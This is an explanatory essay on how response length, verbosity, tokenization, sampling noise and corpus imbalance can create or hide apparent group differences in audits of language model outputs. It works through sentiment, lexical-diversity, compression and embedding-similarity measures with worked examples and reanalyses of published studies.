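# Response length, verbosity and corpus balance as confounds in audits of language model outputs

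## What an audit of model outputs compares

An output audit tests whether a language model's responses differ between groups. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. The groups can be defined by sex, race, dialect or language, and can refer to the person asking or the person described in the answer. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two cases in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*. A third-person audit might have a model summarise a woman's résumé and a man's, while a first-person audit might have a woman and a man ask for the same salary advice. A model can do well on one type of audit and badly on the other.

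The method predates chatbots. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent employers matching résumés under different names. Résumés with White-sounding names drew more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Each employer either called back or didn't, but an audit of a language model usually has to compare text. Two sets of answers can differ for reasons unrelated to how the model treats people. One set may contain longer answers, more duplicates, or gaps where requests failed.

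### Five steps, and the false difference that can enter at each

In a small audit, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) collected career advice from two older models, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B. They wrote 30 requests and put a sentence of self-description before each, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Two ages, two sexes and two origins gave eight versions of every request. Researchers call such versions, which match word for word except for the group cue, counterfactual prompts. Versions that differ in dialect cannot match this closely, because the wording is itself the cue, so Abeliuk and colleagues require only that the two versions ask for the same thing.

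The wording of the prompts can create a false difference between groups, because a cue for race or gender also changes other features of the prompt. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent models 14.8 million prompts that signalled race and gender through names, dialect, earlier conversation or a plain label. The type of cue explained 45% of the variance in how hard the prompts were to read, and reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least two cues for race led to opposite conclusions about which group the model favoured.

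Even a minimal edit has this problem. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead kept the gender and reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, a rate they could not distinguish from the first. With the same kind of comparison, they still found a clear gender bias in a task where models infer occupations from biographies.

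The auditor then generates responses to the prompts. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 (temperature sets how much chance enters the choice of each word), capped each response at 300 tokens, or word pieces, and took one response per version. One response is a thin sample because a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time. In *Instability Floors* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of sixteen invented patient cases, changing nothing between runs. Its decision differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An auditor who swapped the patient's race between two runs and saw the decision change could easily mistake this noise for bias.

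The noise can also hide a real bias. Suppose a model recommends a treatment with probability p for one group and q for the other. Two runs for the first group disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which Bellibatlu and colleagues call the instability floor. One run from each group disagrees with a probability equal to the average of the two floors plus (p − q)². If p is 45% and q is 55%, the floor for each group is 49.5%, and the rate of disagreement between groups is 50.5%. A ten-point gap in treatment therefore raises the disagreement rate by only one point, so a rate near the floor is poor evidence of fairness. The direction of the changes is much better evidence, since about 30 of every hundred pairs would favour the second group and 20 the first.

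The next step is to clean the responses. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues retried a failed request up to three times and excluded it if it still failed. This does no harm as long as failures are equally common across groups. If a model refuses, stalls or reaches its length limit more often for one group, the remaining responses are a selected set, and the group's average can shift even though no individual answer has changed. To check for this, Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, counted every invalid answer, then shuffled the failures among eight patient identities 20,000 times to see whether the real pattern stood out from the shuffled ones.

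The auditor then has to turn each response into a number. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues scored sentiment and counted polite phrases, negative phrases and hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps". Length can produce a false difference in such counts, because a longer answer has more room for these words. They define hedging as a rate per 100 words, which should correct for length. Yet every hedging average in their results is, to two decimals, a multiple of 1/30, which suggests raw counts averaged over 30 responses, since rates per 100 words would not follow this pattern. If these are raw counts, GPT-4 hedged 22 times in 30 answers to younger US-born men and 12 times in 30 answers to older US-born women. Using raw counts probably matters little here, since the prompts asked for 120 to 150 words and every group's average was between 145 and 156, but it could decide the result of an audit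 with unequal lengths.

The last step is a statistical test. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared answers to the same request across every pair of identities, 28 pairs per model. For each comparison they computed a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. With 28 pairs, two models and the two measures they focus on, sentiment and hedging, there are 112 tests, and chance alone could put five or six of them below 0.05. Their tables of the largest differences contain three results below that threshold. The usual remedy is a correction for multiple comparisons, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. They did not apply one, and they present their findings as hypotheses for others to check.

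### How large these effects are beside the biases

These artefacts matter because they can be about as large as the biases that auditors look for, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, which judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The applications were identical apart from the name. The models rated some from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no on others, and ranked others in sets of four. Three domains, three formats and four group contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian against White, women against men) made 36 planned contrasts, none of which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

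Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 of a rank, or 0.094 standard deviations, a unit that scales a difference by how much the results vary overall. The largest demographic effect on the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The margin of error on the gap between the two effects includes zero, so the data support saying that list order mattered as much as demographics, but not that it mattered more. Vohra and Ravikiran had rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often in each position. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first would have measured a preference for White applicants that came from the list order.

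Their null result doesn't show that the five models are unbiased. To learn what they could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. In the hiring rankings, they collected enough extra data to rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 of a rank, which is below the 0.067 that an earlier study of charitable aid had reported for Asian claimants. A penalty of 0.067 in lending or triage could have gone undetected. The hiring ratings favoured Black applicants by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correction. Names were also the only cue to group membership. The models may well have small biases, but these would be no larger than the effect of being listed first, and the same study's side test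 of different wordings produced a false racial gap several times larger because the groups' names appeared on different applications.

### Groups within one model, and models against each other

An audit of model outputs may compare a model's answers for group A with the same model's answers for group B, or it may compare one model with another. Length affects these comparisons very differently, but people often confuse them.

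Models differ widely in verbosity, the tendency to write long responses to a given prompt. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models the same 304 prompts, each answerable in very few words, and counted the characters beyond a minimal sufficient reply. The typical excess varied by an order of magnitude across models. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with one word, while DeepSeek-v3.2 added Jupiter's diameter, mass, composition and famous storm. Models also differ in how much they write when giving advice. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), the median response through the API was 276 words for Claude and 45 for Gemini.

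Within one model, both groups share this habit. As a rough sketch, treat the length of a response as a sum:

length = model's verbosity + what the prompt calls for + effect of the group cue + chance

Subtracting group B's results from group A's, on the same prompts in the same model, cancels the first two terms and leaves the effect of the cue, plus chance. A comparison between two models, such as Claude and Gemini, still includes their difference in verbosity and anything that depends on it. Claude's answers might contain more hedging words than Gemini's only because they contain more words.

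The sum doesn't allow for the possibility that verbosity multiplies the effect of a cue instead of just adding to it. If a cue shortened every answer by a tenth, the gap would be about 28 words in Claude and fewer than 5 in Gemini. An auditor who ranked models by the gap in words would call Claude more biased, a mistake that comparing percentages would avoid.

Treatment recommendations, like response length, can vary more between models than between patient groups. Young and Matthews compared 24 model configurations on the same pain cases. The reference patient, a White man, received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another, although differences in software, provider and prompt format may account for some of that range. Within configurations, they made 1,386 comparisons between patient identities, and none was statistically significant after correction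 across the whole set. An auditor who drew one group's answers mostly from the first configuration and the other group's mostly from the second would find a large disparity that neither configuration had on its own.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor sends one model 500 requests for advice, each in two versions that differ only in a cue for group A or group B. No request fails, so the auditor has 500 responses per group. The responses average 200 words for group A and 150 for group B, for totals of 100,000 and 75,000 words.

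What the audit has found depends on why group B's answers are 50 words shorter. Suppose the auditor collected them on a second day, using a script in which someone had left a lower cap on response length. The cap is then a confounder, a factor outside the group's treatment that differs between the two sets and also affects the measured outcome. Epidemiologists define the term more strictly. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* gives three conditions: the factor independently affects the outcome, it is related to the exposure without being a result of it, and it does not lie on the path between the two. If we take the group cue as the exposure, the cap meets all three. It shortens answers whichever group is asking, it happened to be in place only for group B, and the cue did not cause it. The auditor should remove the cap's influence, ideally by collecting the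 answers again.

Now suppose there was no cap, and the model wrote less when it was given the cue for group B. Length is then a mediator, meaning that the cue changes length, which in turn affects the outcome. If the auditor is counting useful suggestions and the shorter answers contain fewer of them, group B has lost suggestions because of the cue, and adjusting for length would hide part of that loss. The guide *Regression adjustment for causal inference* warns against the same error in medicine. Exercise lowers body weight, which improves blood sugar, so a researcher who adjusts for obesity can underestimate the overall effect of exercise. Sometimes an auditor does want to know what difference would remain at equal length (the direct effect), but that is a separate quantity from the whole difference the cue makes (the total effect).

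The averages are 200 and 150 words in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the auditor has to check the recorded settings and date of each request, and whether group B's answers stop mid-sentence.

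## How length moves word counts, sentiment and diversity scores

The invented audit measured length in words. The auditor could have used characters or tokens and reached much the same conclusion if both groups write in the same language, but if their languages differ, the choice of unit can change which group appears to have received longer answers.

### Words, characters and tokens

Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, put 68 questions about ethics, culture, health and social life to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each question in English and in Norwegian, and for each version requested one answer in English and one in Norwegian, giving four conditions. After dropping questions that a model refused in any condition, they had 1,348 answers, 337 per condition.

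When the question and answer were both in English, answers averaged 427.8 words and 614.1 tokens. When both were in Norwegian, answers averaged 344.6 words and 804.3 tokens, which is 19% fewer words but 31% more tokens. An auditor using the same files could therefore report that Norwegian speakers get less text than English speakers if they counted words, or more text if they counted tokens.

Norwegian compounds are written as single words, so "information density" becomes *informasjonstetthet* and the word count drops. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are trained mostly on English and split Norwegian words into more pieces. The averages above give 2.3 tokens per Norwegian word and 1.4 per English word. Nguyen and colleagues used one reference tokenizer for all five models, so 804.3 is a standardized measure of length and not the number of tokens each model produced.

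Even when a length gap has the same direction in every unit, its size can vary by unit. Norwegian answers to English questions had 52% fewer words and 54% fewer characters than English answers to the same questions, but only 25% fewer tokens.

Providers set length limits in tokens, so the unit matters here too. Three of the five models had a limit of 1,000 tokens, enough for about 700 English words or 430 Norwegian ones. Of the 110 answers that stopped without closing punctuation, 58 were Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions, so the average of 344.6 words may well be too low.

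A safer comparison keeps the language of the answer fixed. When the models answered in English, English questions got 427.8 words and Norwegian questions got 268.2, a drop of 37% that doesn't depend on how Norwegian spells its compounds. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question's language, because only the Norwegian prompts included an instruction to answer in English.

### Counts, rates and flags

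A rate per 100 words corrects a count for length only when the count grows in proportion to length. Suppose every answer in the invented audit opens with a stock disclaimer containing three hedges and has, on average, one other hedge per 100 words of its total length. Group A's 200-word answers then average 5 hedges, or 2.5 per 100 words, and group B's 150-word answers average 4.5, or 3.0 per 100 words. The model hedges more with group A by raw count and more with group B by rate, even though it follows the same hedging pattern with both.

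Nguyen and colleagues report an extreme case of a rate that depends on length. They calculated the "information density" of each answer as its number of keywords per 100 words, but counted no more than 30 keywords per answer. All but the shortest answers came close to 30, so the measure was little more than 30 divided by the answer's length. Norwegian answers to English questions scored 20.16, about twice the 9.67 for English answers to the same questions, because the Norwegian answers were shorter. Nguyen and colleagues present the gap as a difference in length.

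Auditors often reduce an answer to a yes or no, such as whether it contains a stereotyped word. If each word has the same independent chance p of being the flagged term, an answer of L words contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^L

Suppose a model uses a term with probability 0.002 per word for one group and 0.001 for the other. In answers of 100 words, the share containing the term at least once differs by 8.6 percentage points between the groups. The gap is 19.2 points at 300 words and peaks at 25 points near 700 words. It then shrinks, because at greater lengths nearly every answer in both groups contains the term, and at 3,000 words it is 4.7 points.

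Two models with the same bias per word can therefore get very different bias scores. With the two values of p above, the gap between groups would be 18.3 points at Claude's median length in *Not the Same Protector* (276 words) and 4.2 points at Gemini's (45 words), so Claude would look four times as biased.

Within one model, a difference in length is enough to produce a gap. If p is 0.002 for both groups, 33.0% of the 200-word answers contain the term and 25.9% of the 150-word ones do. An auditor can't reliably recover p by running the formula backwards, because real words aren't independent. An answer that has used a term once is more likely to use it again, so at the same average rate fewer answers contain it than the formula predicts.

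### Sentiment

VADER is a program that scores the sentiment of a text from a word list, and its designers built it for social media posts. Each word on the list has a valence, a positive or negative number for how good or bad the word sounds. The program adjusts these for context and adds them up. "Very" strengthens a nearby word, for example, and "not" multiplies its valence by −0.74. The version that Hutto, Klein and colleagues wrote for NLTK, a Python toolkit, then turns the sum S into a "compound" score between −1 and 1, as their *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* shows:

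compound = S / √(S² + 15)

Because S is a sum, doubling the length of an answer while keeping the same tone doubles S. S values of 4, 8 and 16 give compound scores of 0.72, 0.90 and 0.97. If answers from both groups in the invented audit have the same tone and gain 2 points of valence per 100 words, group A's longer answers have an S of 4 and score 0.72, while group B's have an S of 3 and score 0.61.

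The formula has the opposite fault in long answers. Raising S from 16 to 32 moves the score only from 0.97 to 0.99, so an auditor would hardly notice if a model were twice as positive towards one group as towards another. The formula also treats positive and negative sums symmetrically, so longer answers on grim topics score as more negative. If an audit mixes cheerful and grim prompts, length could affect the scores for each kind, but the effects could cancel out in the average.

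Two rules in the code suit tweets better than long answers. The program halves every valence before the first "but" and multiplies every valence after it by 1.5, across the whole text rather than just the sentence. If the "but" comes in the opening sentence of an answer whose valences add up to 4, almost all of that sum grows by half and the score rises from 0.72 to about 0.84. Longer answers are more likely to contain a "but". The program also judges every occurrence of a repeated word by the context of the first, so if an answer begins by calling something "not good", every later "good" counts as negated too.

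VADER also reports the shares of a text that are positive, negative and neutral. These shares stay the same if an answer doubles in length with the same mix of words, but neutral padding changes them. For example, a 100-word answer with four positive words, each with a valence of 2, has a compound score of 0.90 and a positive share of 0.11. Adding 100 neutral words leaves the compound score at 0.90 but cuts the positive share to 0.06. Which score is safer depends on what the longer answers add, so an auditor has to read some of them.

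### Type-token ratio and moving windows

Auditors who want to know whether a model writes more repetitively for one group often start with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In the sentence "the nurse called the doctor and the doctor called the ward", the ratio is 1 after three words, 5/6 (0.83) after six, and 6/11 (0.55) after all eleven. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer because every word adds to the total, but only new words add to the number of different words, and new words become rarer as "the" and the words of the topic recur.

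Under Heaps' law, a text of n words has roughly K × n^β different words, with β below 1. The type-token ratio is then roughly K × n^(β − 1), which falls as n rises. If β were 0.7, group B's 150-word answers would have a ratio about 9% higher than group A's 200-word answers, even with no difference in vocabulary.

A common remedy is to cut all texts to the same length before measuring diversity, as *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) did. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) uses the whole text instead. It takes the ratio for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on to the end, and averages the results. Because these windows are all the same size, a longer text doesn't score lower just for being longer.

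The window size has to suit the length of the answers. *Three Buddhist Vocabularies* (2026) uses a 500-word window, which suits a large body of scripture, but no single answer in the invented audit is that long. The auditor would have to use a smaller window or join the answers. If the answers are joined, a 500-word window spans two or three of group A's answers and three or four of group B's. If every answer opens with the same phrase, that phrase appears more often in group B's windows and lowers group B's diversity score.

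Something similar may have happened in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), which used a 500-token window on posts from Telegram and Reddit. The Reddit sources scored lower, which the paper attributes to their shorter comments. But a short comment on its own usually has a high type-token ratio, so the more likely reason is that each window covered many comments on the same subject. The paper also excluded a Russian-language source because Russian words have many endings and each form counts as a different word. MATTR does not reduce this problem, which would also affect an audit that compares languages.

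In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) gave an essay question from an English exam to 240 people and four ChatGPT models. Each model wrote 30 essays. The question required at least 250 words. The people averaged 273 and the models 466. The people received a flat fee, so many probably stopped soon after the minimum, and the difference in length is weak evidence about their vocabulary.

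Counting all forms of a word as one, the model essays contained 249.3 different words on average and the human essays 131.0. That comparison is nearly useless by itself because the model essays were 1.7 times as long. Dividing the average number of different words by the average essay length gives a type-token ratio of about 0.54 for the models and 0.48 for the people. Length can't explain the models' higher ratio, since longer essays should have lower ones. MATTR was also higher for the models, with 43.0 different words per 50-word window compared with 38.5 for the people.

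Between the models, the measures disagree:

| Model | Words per essay | Different words | Different words per 50-word window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 313 | 45.0 |

GPT-4.5 wrote short essays and used the fewest different words of the four models, but it came second on MATTR. An auditor who compared only vocabulary sizes would have called it the most repetitive.

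Most of the literature finds the opposite. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveyed 44 studies, and nearly all of those that measured lexical diversity found it lower in models than in people. More than half of the 44 used GPT-3.5, and the essays came from a single question, so the findings needn't conflict. Length could explain part of the disagreement, since models often write more than people and a plain type-token ratio falls as text gets longer. But it can't explain all of it. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), the model answers were about three times as long as the human ones, but the human vocabulary still grew much faster on fitted Heaps' law curves, which allow a comparison at equal length.

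Some researchers adjust the ratio itself. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) divided by the number of all n-grams, so that distinct-1 is the type-token ratio. The expectation-adjusted version, EAD, divides instead by the number of different items one would expect from C random draws out of V equally likely ones. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives this number as

V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C)

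EAD's adjustment barely changes the score for a single answer. If a vocabulary has 50,000 equally likely words, 300 draws should produce about 299 different ones, so the score is divided by 299 instead of 300. For pairs of words, the paper squares the vocabulary size, and the adjustment disappears. Real words aren't equally likely, so they repeat much sooner than the formula predicts. EAD makes a noticeable difference only for large sets of text, since 100,000 draws from the same vocabulary should produce about 43,200 different words.

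### Compression ratio and Self-BLEU

The measures so far mostly deal with repetition within a text. An auditor may also want to know whether a model gives everyone in a group much the same answer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) compares ways to measure this and comes with a software package for them.

One of these is the compression ratio. To compute it, the auditor joins all the answers into one file, compresses it with the program gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. Some papers instead divide the compressed size by the original size, so a lower number means more repetition.

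Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. The auditor scores each answer using the other answers as references and averages the results, so a higher number again means more repetition. Self-BLEU is much slower to compute. Shaib and colleagues estimated that it and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

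They tried the measures on news summaries that six models of the time had written for 500 articles, and on the human texts that went with them. They then cut every text to the length of the shortest summary of the same article and measured again:

| Source | Average words | Compression ratio, full | Compression ratio, cut | Self-BLEU, full | Self-BLEU, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human article | 452 | 2.615 | 2.268 | 0.003 | 0 |
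| First three sentences of the article | 76 | 2.369 | 2.274 | 0 | 0 |
| Human summary | 52 | 2.277 | 2.189 | 0 | 0 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.724 | 2.393 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.499 | 2.320 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.543 | 2.960 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| StableBeluga | 91 | 2.452 | 2.288 | 0.047 | 0 |
| FlanT5 | 64 | 2.453 | 2.288 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.361 | 2.287 | 0.001 | 0 |

The journalists' articles look more repetitive than the summaries of five of the six models at full length, but less repetitive than those of all six after the cut. The first two rows compare articles with their own opening sentences, so the writers and subjects are the same, yet the ratios are 2.615 and 2.369. The difference nearly vanishes once both have the same length.

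Llama-2 is the exception, with a ratio that rises from 2.543 to 2.960. The 2.960 may be a misprint, because on a second set of articles, where the cut was even larger, Llama-2's ratio fell from 2.634 to 2.345. If the figure is correct, a stock opening could explain the rise, since it takes up a larger share of a text that loses its ending.

Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with length, but truncation brought it down to zero for Mistral and StableBeluga, the only two models with scores well above zero. The same happened on the second set of articles. The phrases their summaries shared must have depended on the text that truncation removed. A score of zero after truncation therefore doesn't show that a model's answers were varied, and Shaib and colleagues warn that truncation hides repetition towards the end of longer texts.

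Length can't explain every high compression ratio. On the second set, FlanT5 wrote the shortest summaries of any model, at 21 words, but their ratio was 2.666, against 2.276 for human summaries of the same length. Shaib and colleagues reason throughout that length may explain why a longer set of texts looks more repetitive, but that when a shorter set does, the repetition is probably real. By the same reasoning, an auditor can trust some differences without correcting for length, though stock openings are a reason for caution because they make up a larger share of short answers.

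Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, gave 100 creative writing prompts to Llama-3.3-70B, then repeated them with an instruction not to exceed the length of a human answer. The compression ratio fell from 2.77 to 2.57, close to the 2.51 of the human answers. A score for long phrases that recur across answers fell from 1.89 to 0.52, slightly below the human 0.55. They conclude that a length limit makes the model more diverse. But the scores could also have fallen because the answers were shorter, even if the model was just as repetitive as before, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

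The measured difference between two groups of texts can also change with length. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compared human and model texts of 466 to 489 words and found the model texts more compressible. They then measured compressibility as each text grew one sentence at a time. Human texts levelled off, but the model texts kept getting more compressible after about 20 sentences. An audit of short answers could therefore miss a difference in repetition that appears only in long ones, even if it matched the two groups exactly on length.

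Researchers who train models for diversity face the same problem, because a model can raise its diversity score by writing less. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) reran an earlier method that uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is, to pick the more diverse of two stories as a training example. The stories it picked were on average 49.9 words shorter than the ones it rejected. When the researchers allowed only pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words, the average difference fell to 1.4 words. They also proposed a score, based on 800,000 generated stories, that ranks each text only against others with the same number of words. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead holds the average length steady during training, because some of its scores come from AI judges and dividing those scores by length would make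 little sense.

Deshpande and colleagues also point out a diversity measure with the opposite bias. It compares word meanings using embeddings and gives longer texts higher scores.

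## How length moves embedding similarity

Auditors often embed whole answers and measure how similar they are to each other. On this measure, unlike the one Deshpande and colleagues criticised, longer texts usually look more alike. This matters because much of the evidence that language models describe some social groups as more alike than others comes from the same measure.

### The claim and the formula

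Psychologists have long found that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Later studies traced part of the effect to status, since members of low-status groups also tended to see their own group as more uniform. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, found a similar bias in ChatGPT, whose texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about White Americans. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, list this "homogeneity bias" alongside biased character descriptions and story themes. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that a model should always name the same capital of France, but that uniform descriptions of a group hide how much its members differ.

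The usual measure starts from the cosine between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. After scaling every embedding to length one, the auditor can get the cosine by multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results. The homogeneity H of a set of n texts is the mean cosine over all pairs. If s is the sum of the n embeddings and s' is its transpose, then

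H = (s's − n) / (n(n − 1))

Multiplying out s's gives the product of every embedding with every embedding, including n products of an embedding with itself, each equal to 1. Subtracting n leaves the n(n − 1) products between different texts, and dividing by n(n − 1) gives their average, H. When n is large, H is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding.

Any direction that all the texts share therefore inflates H. Let a be the share of each embedding's squared length that lies along the shared direction, and let r be the mean cosine between what remains of the embeddings once that direction is removed. Then

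H = a + (1 − a)r

Suppose a is 0.92 and r is 0.1, which makes H 0.928. If the texts became twice as alike in everything except the shared direction, r would rise to 0.2 but H would rise by only 0.008. Increasing a from 0.92 to 0.93 would raise H by 0.009, even if r stayed at 0.1.

Values like these are realistic for some encoders, the models that produce embeddings. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, embedded Reddit comments with three encoders. Random pairs of comments had a mean cosine of 0.924 under DeBERTa, 0.520 under BGE and 0.111 under mpnet. BGE and mpnet were trained to place similar texts close together, unlike DeBERTa. A single direction accounted for 99.9% of DeBERTa's H.

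Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, found that the average distance between sentences settled near 0.2, 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the encoder. An auditor therefore can't compare an H from one encoder with an H from another. The three encoders do about equally well in practical tasks, so an encoder with a high baseline can still be useful.

### Why longer texts sit closer together

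Embeddings of longer texts tend to cluster together, which Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) call "length collapse". They trace it to self-attention, the step in which an encoder mixes information between the words of a text. This mixing smooths away fine differences, and the smoothing gets stronger as the text grows.

Gao and colleagues put the blame on pooling instead. An encoder has to compress a text into one vector, which comes out roughly as an average of its sentences, and averages of varied sentences tend to land near the middle of the space. A simple sketch shows how this could work. Suppose every text is the average of m sentences, sentences from different texts have a mean cosine of S, and sentences from the same text have a mean cosine of T. The cosine between two texts is then about

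mS / (1 + (m − 1)T)

If S and T are both 0.2, one-sentence texts have a cosine of 0.2 and ten-sentence texts 0.71. If T is 1, so that each text repeats a single point, the cosine stays at 0.2 however long the texts get. This fits the experiments of Gao and colleagues, who conclude that variety within a text predicts crowding better than length does.

With S at 0.2 and ten sentences per answer, lowering T from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the cosine between answers from 0.43 to 0.54. A group whose answers each cover more varied material could therefore look more homogeneous to an auditor, even at equal length. Real encoders don't simply average sentences, so we can't estimate the size of this effect from the sketch.

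### A published difference that came mostly from length

Liu and Shu rechecked an earlier finding of Liu's. Liu had tracked the homogeneity (H) of 6.06 million comments on two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, from 2019 to 2025. After December 2022, when ChatGPT had just been released, H for right-leaning users of the conservative forum rose 0.0081 above its earlier downward trend, while H for left-leaning users of the liberal forum moved far less. It looked as if AI had made only the conservatives' comments more alike.

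Over the same years, the conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Under DeBERTa, shorter comments have a lower H, so H fell and then levelled off. The statistical model projected the fall into 2023 and beyond, so the levelling off appeared as a rise relative to that projection.

Liu and Shu tested how strongly length affects H by cutting 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the authors and topics were the same at every length. DeBERTa's H rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, eight times the published shift.

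They then ran a length-only placebo, replacing every comment with a random one of similar length, drawn from all groups and months together, and repeating the analysis. The new sets kept their lengths but lost their original authors, topics, dates and politics. The shift for conservatives exceeded the shift for liberals by 0.0089 in the real comments and by an average of 0.0072, or 81% of the real difference, over fifty placebo runs. The result was statistically significant in 58% of the placebo runs.

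The placebo cannot fully separate length from content, because short comments may discuss different things than long ones. Liu and Shu addressed this with a simulation that held content fixed. For every group and month, they built an artificial set from the same pool of 8,000 long comments, cutting the comments to match the lengths in the real set. Apart from chance, the artificial sets differed only in length, yet they reproduced 78% of the original difference under DeBERTa. The share was 96% under BGE and about 100% under mpnet, but the original difference was not significant under either.

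The time-series test also gave too many false positives. In simulations where no group's length changed and nothing happened in December 2022, it found a significant shift in 10 to 15% of runs, rather than the expected 5%. The DeBERTa result (p = 0.021) would have been weak evidence even without the length problem.

After ChatGPT's release, the average answer on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange grew from 103 to 109 words on the site Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux, and DeBERTa's H jumped on both. The placebo jumped slightly more than the real series, so there was no sign that the answers had become more alike in content.

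The encoders also behaved differently on the two platforms. BGE's H rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as Reddit comments went from 10 to 150 words, but hardly changed with length on Stack Exchange. For mpnet, H had no steady trend on Reddit and fell with length on Stack Exchange up to about 40 words. An auditor therefore can't reuse a correction from another dataset, or even assume that longer answers will look more alike.

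### Stratifying and centering

Liu and Shu removed the asymmetry by sorting comments into five length bands, with cuts at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, computing H within each band, and averaging the five values with equal weight. Under DeBERTa, the difference between the groups fell from 3.96 standard deviations of the monthly series to 1.09, which they could not distinguish from zero. The stratified difference was 0.44 under BGE and 0.08 under mpnet. The 1.09 is still more than a quarter of the original difference, so the data no longer support a difference but don't rule out a small one.

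Those bands would not control for length in the invented audit from earlier, where group A's answers average 200 words and group B's 150. Nearly all of the answers would fall into the open-ended top band. An auditor has to choose bands narrow enough that the two groups' answers have similar lengths within each one.

A more common remedy for a shared direction is centering, or subtracting the average embedding of all the texts from each text's embedding. Researchers usually then rescale the results to unit length so that they can take cosines again. Centering didn't remove the effect of length under DeBERTa. H was 0.337 for comments cut to 10 words, 0.026 at 40 words and 0.321 at 150.

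Rescaling can reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu showed this with 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers saw a story idea from an AI. With raw embeddings, stories by writers who saw one AI idea were more alike than stories by writers who saw none, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the encoder. After centering and rescaling, the AI-idea stories were less alike than the others, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

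The reversal happened because the AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average. Subtracting that average left them with short vectors that largely reflected each story's individual features. Rescaling stretched these vectors to the same length as the others, so stories that had been close together now had vectors pointing in unrelated directions. Measuring each story's squared distance from its own group's average avoids the problem, because subtracting the same vector from every story doesn't change these distances. On that measure, the AI-assisted stories were again more alike, by 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations.

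### From forum posts to model answers

Liu and Shu's main data are forum posts rather than model outputs. The figures of 81% and 78% describe two forums over seven years, during which comment length changed considerably. An output audit usually compares groups at one point in time, with matched prompts, and the gap in length may be small. The encoder's behaviour still carries over to audits, because it processes a 150-word text in the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

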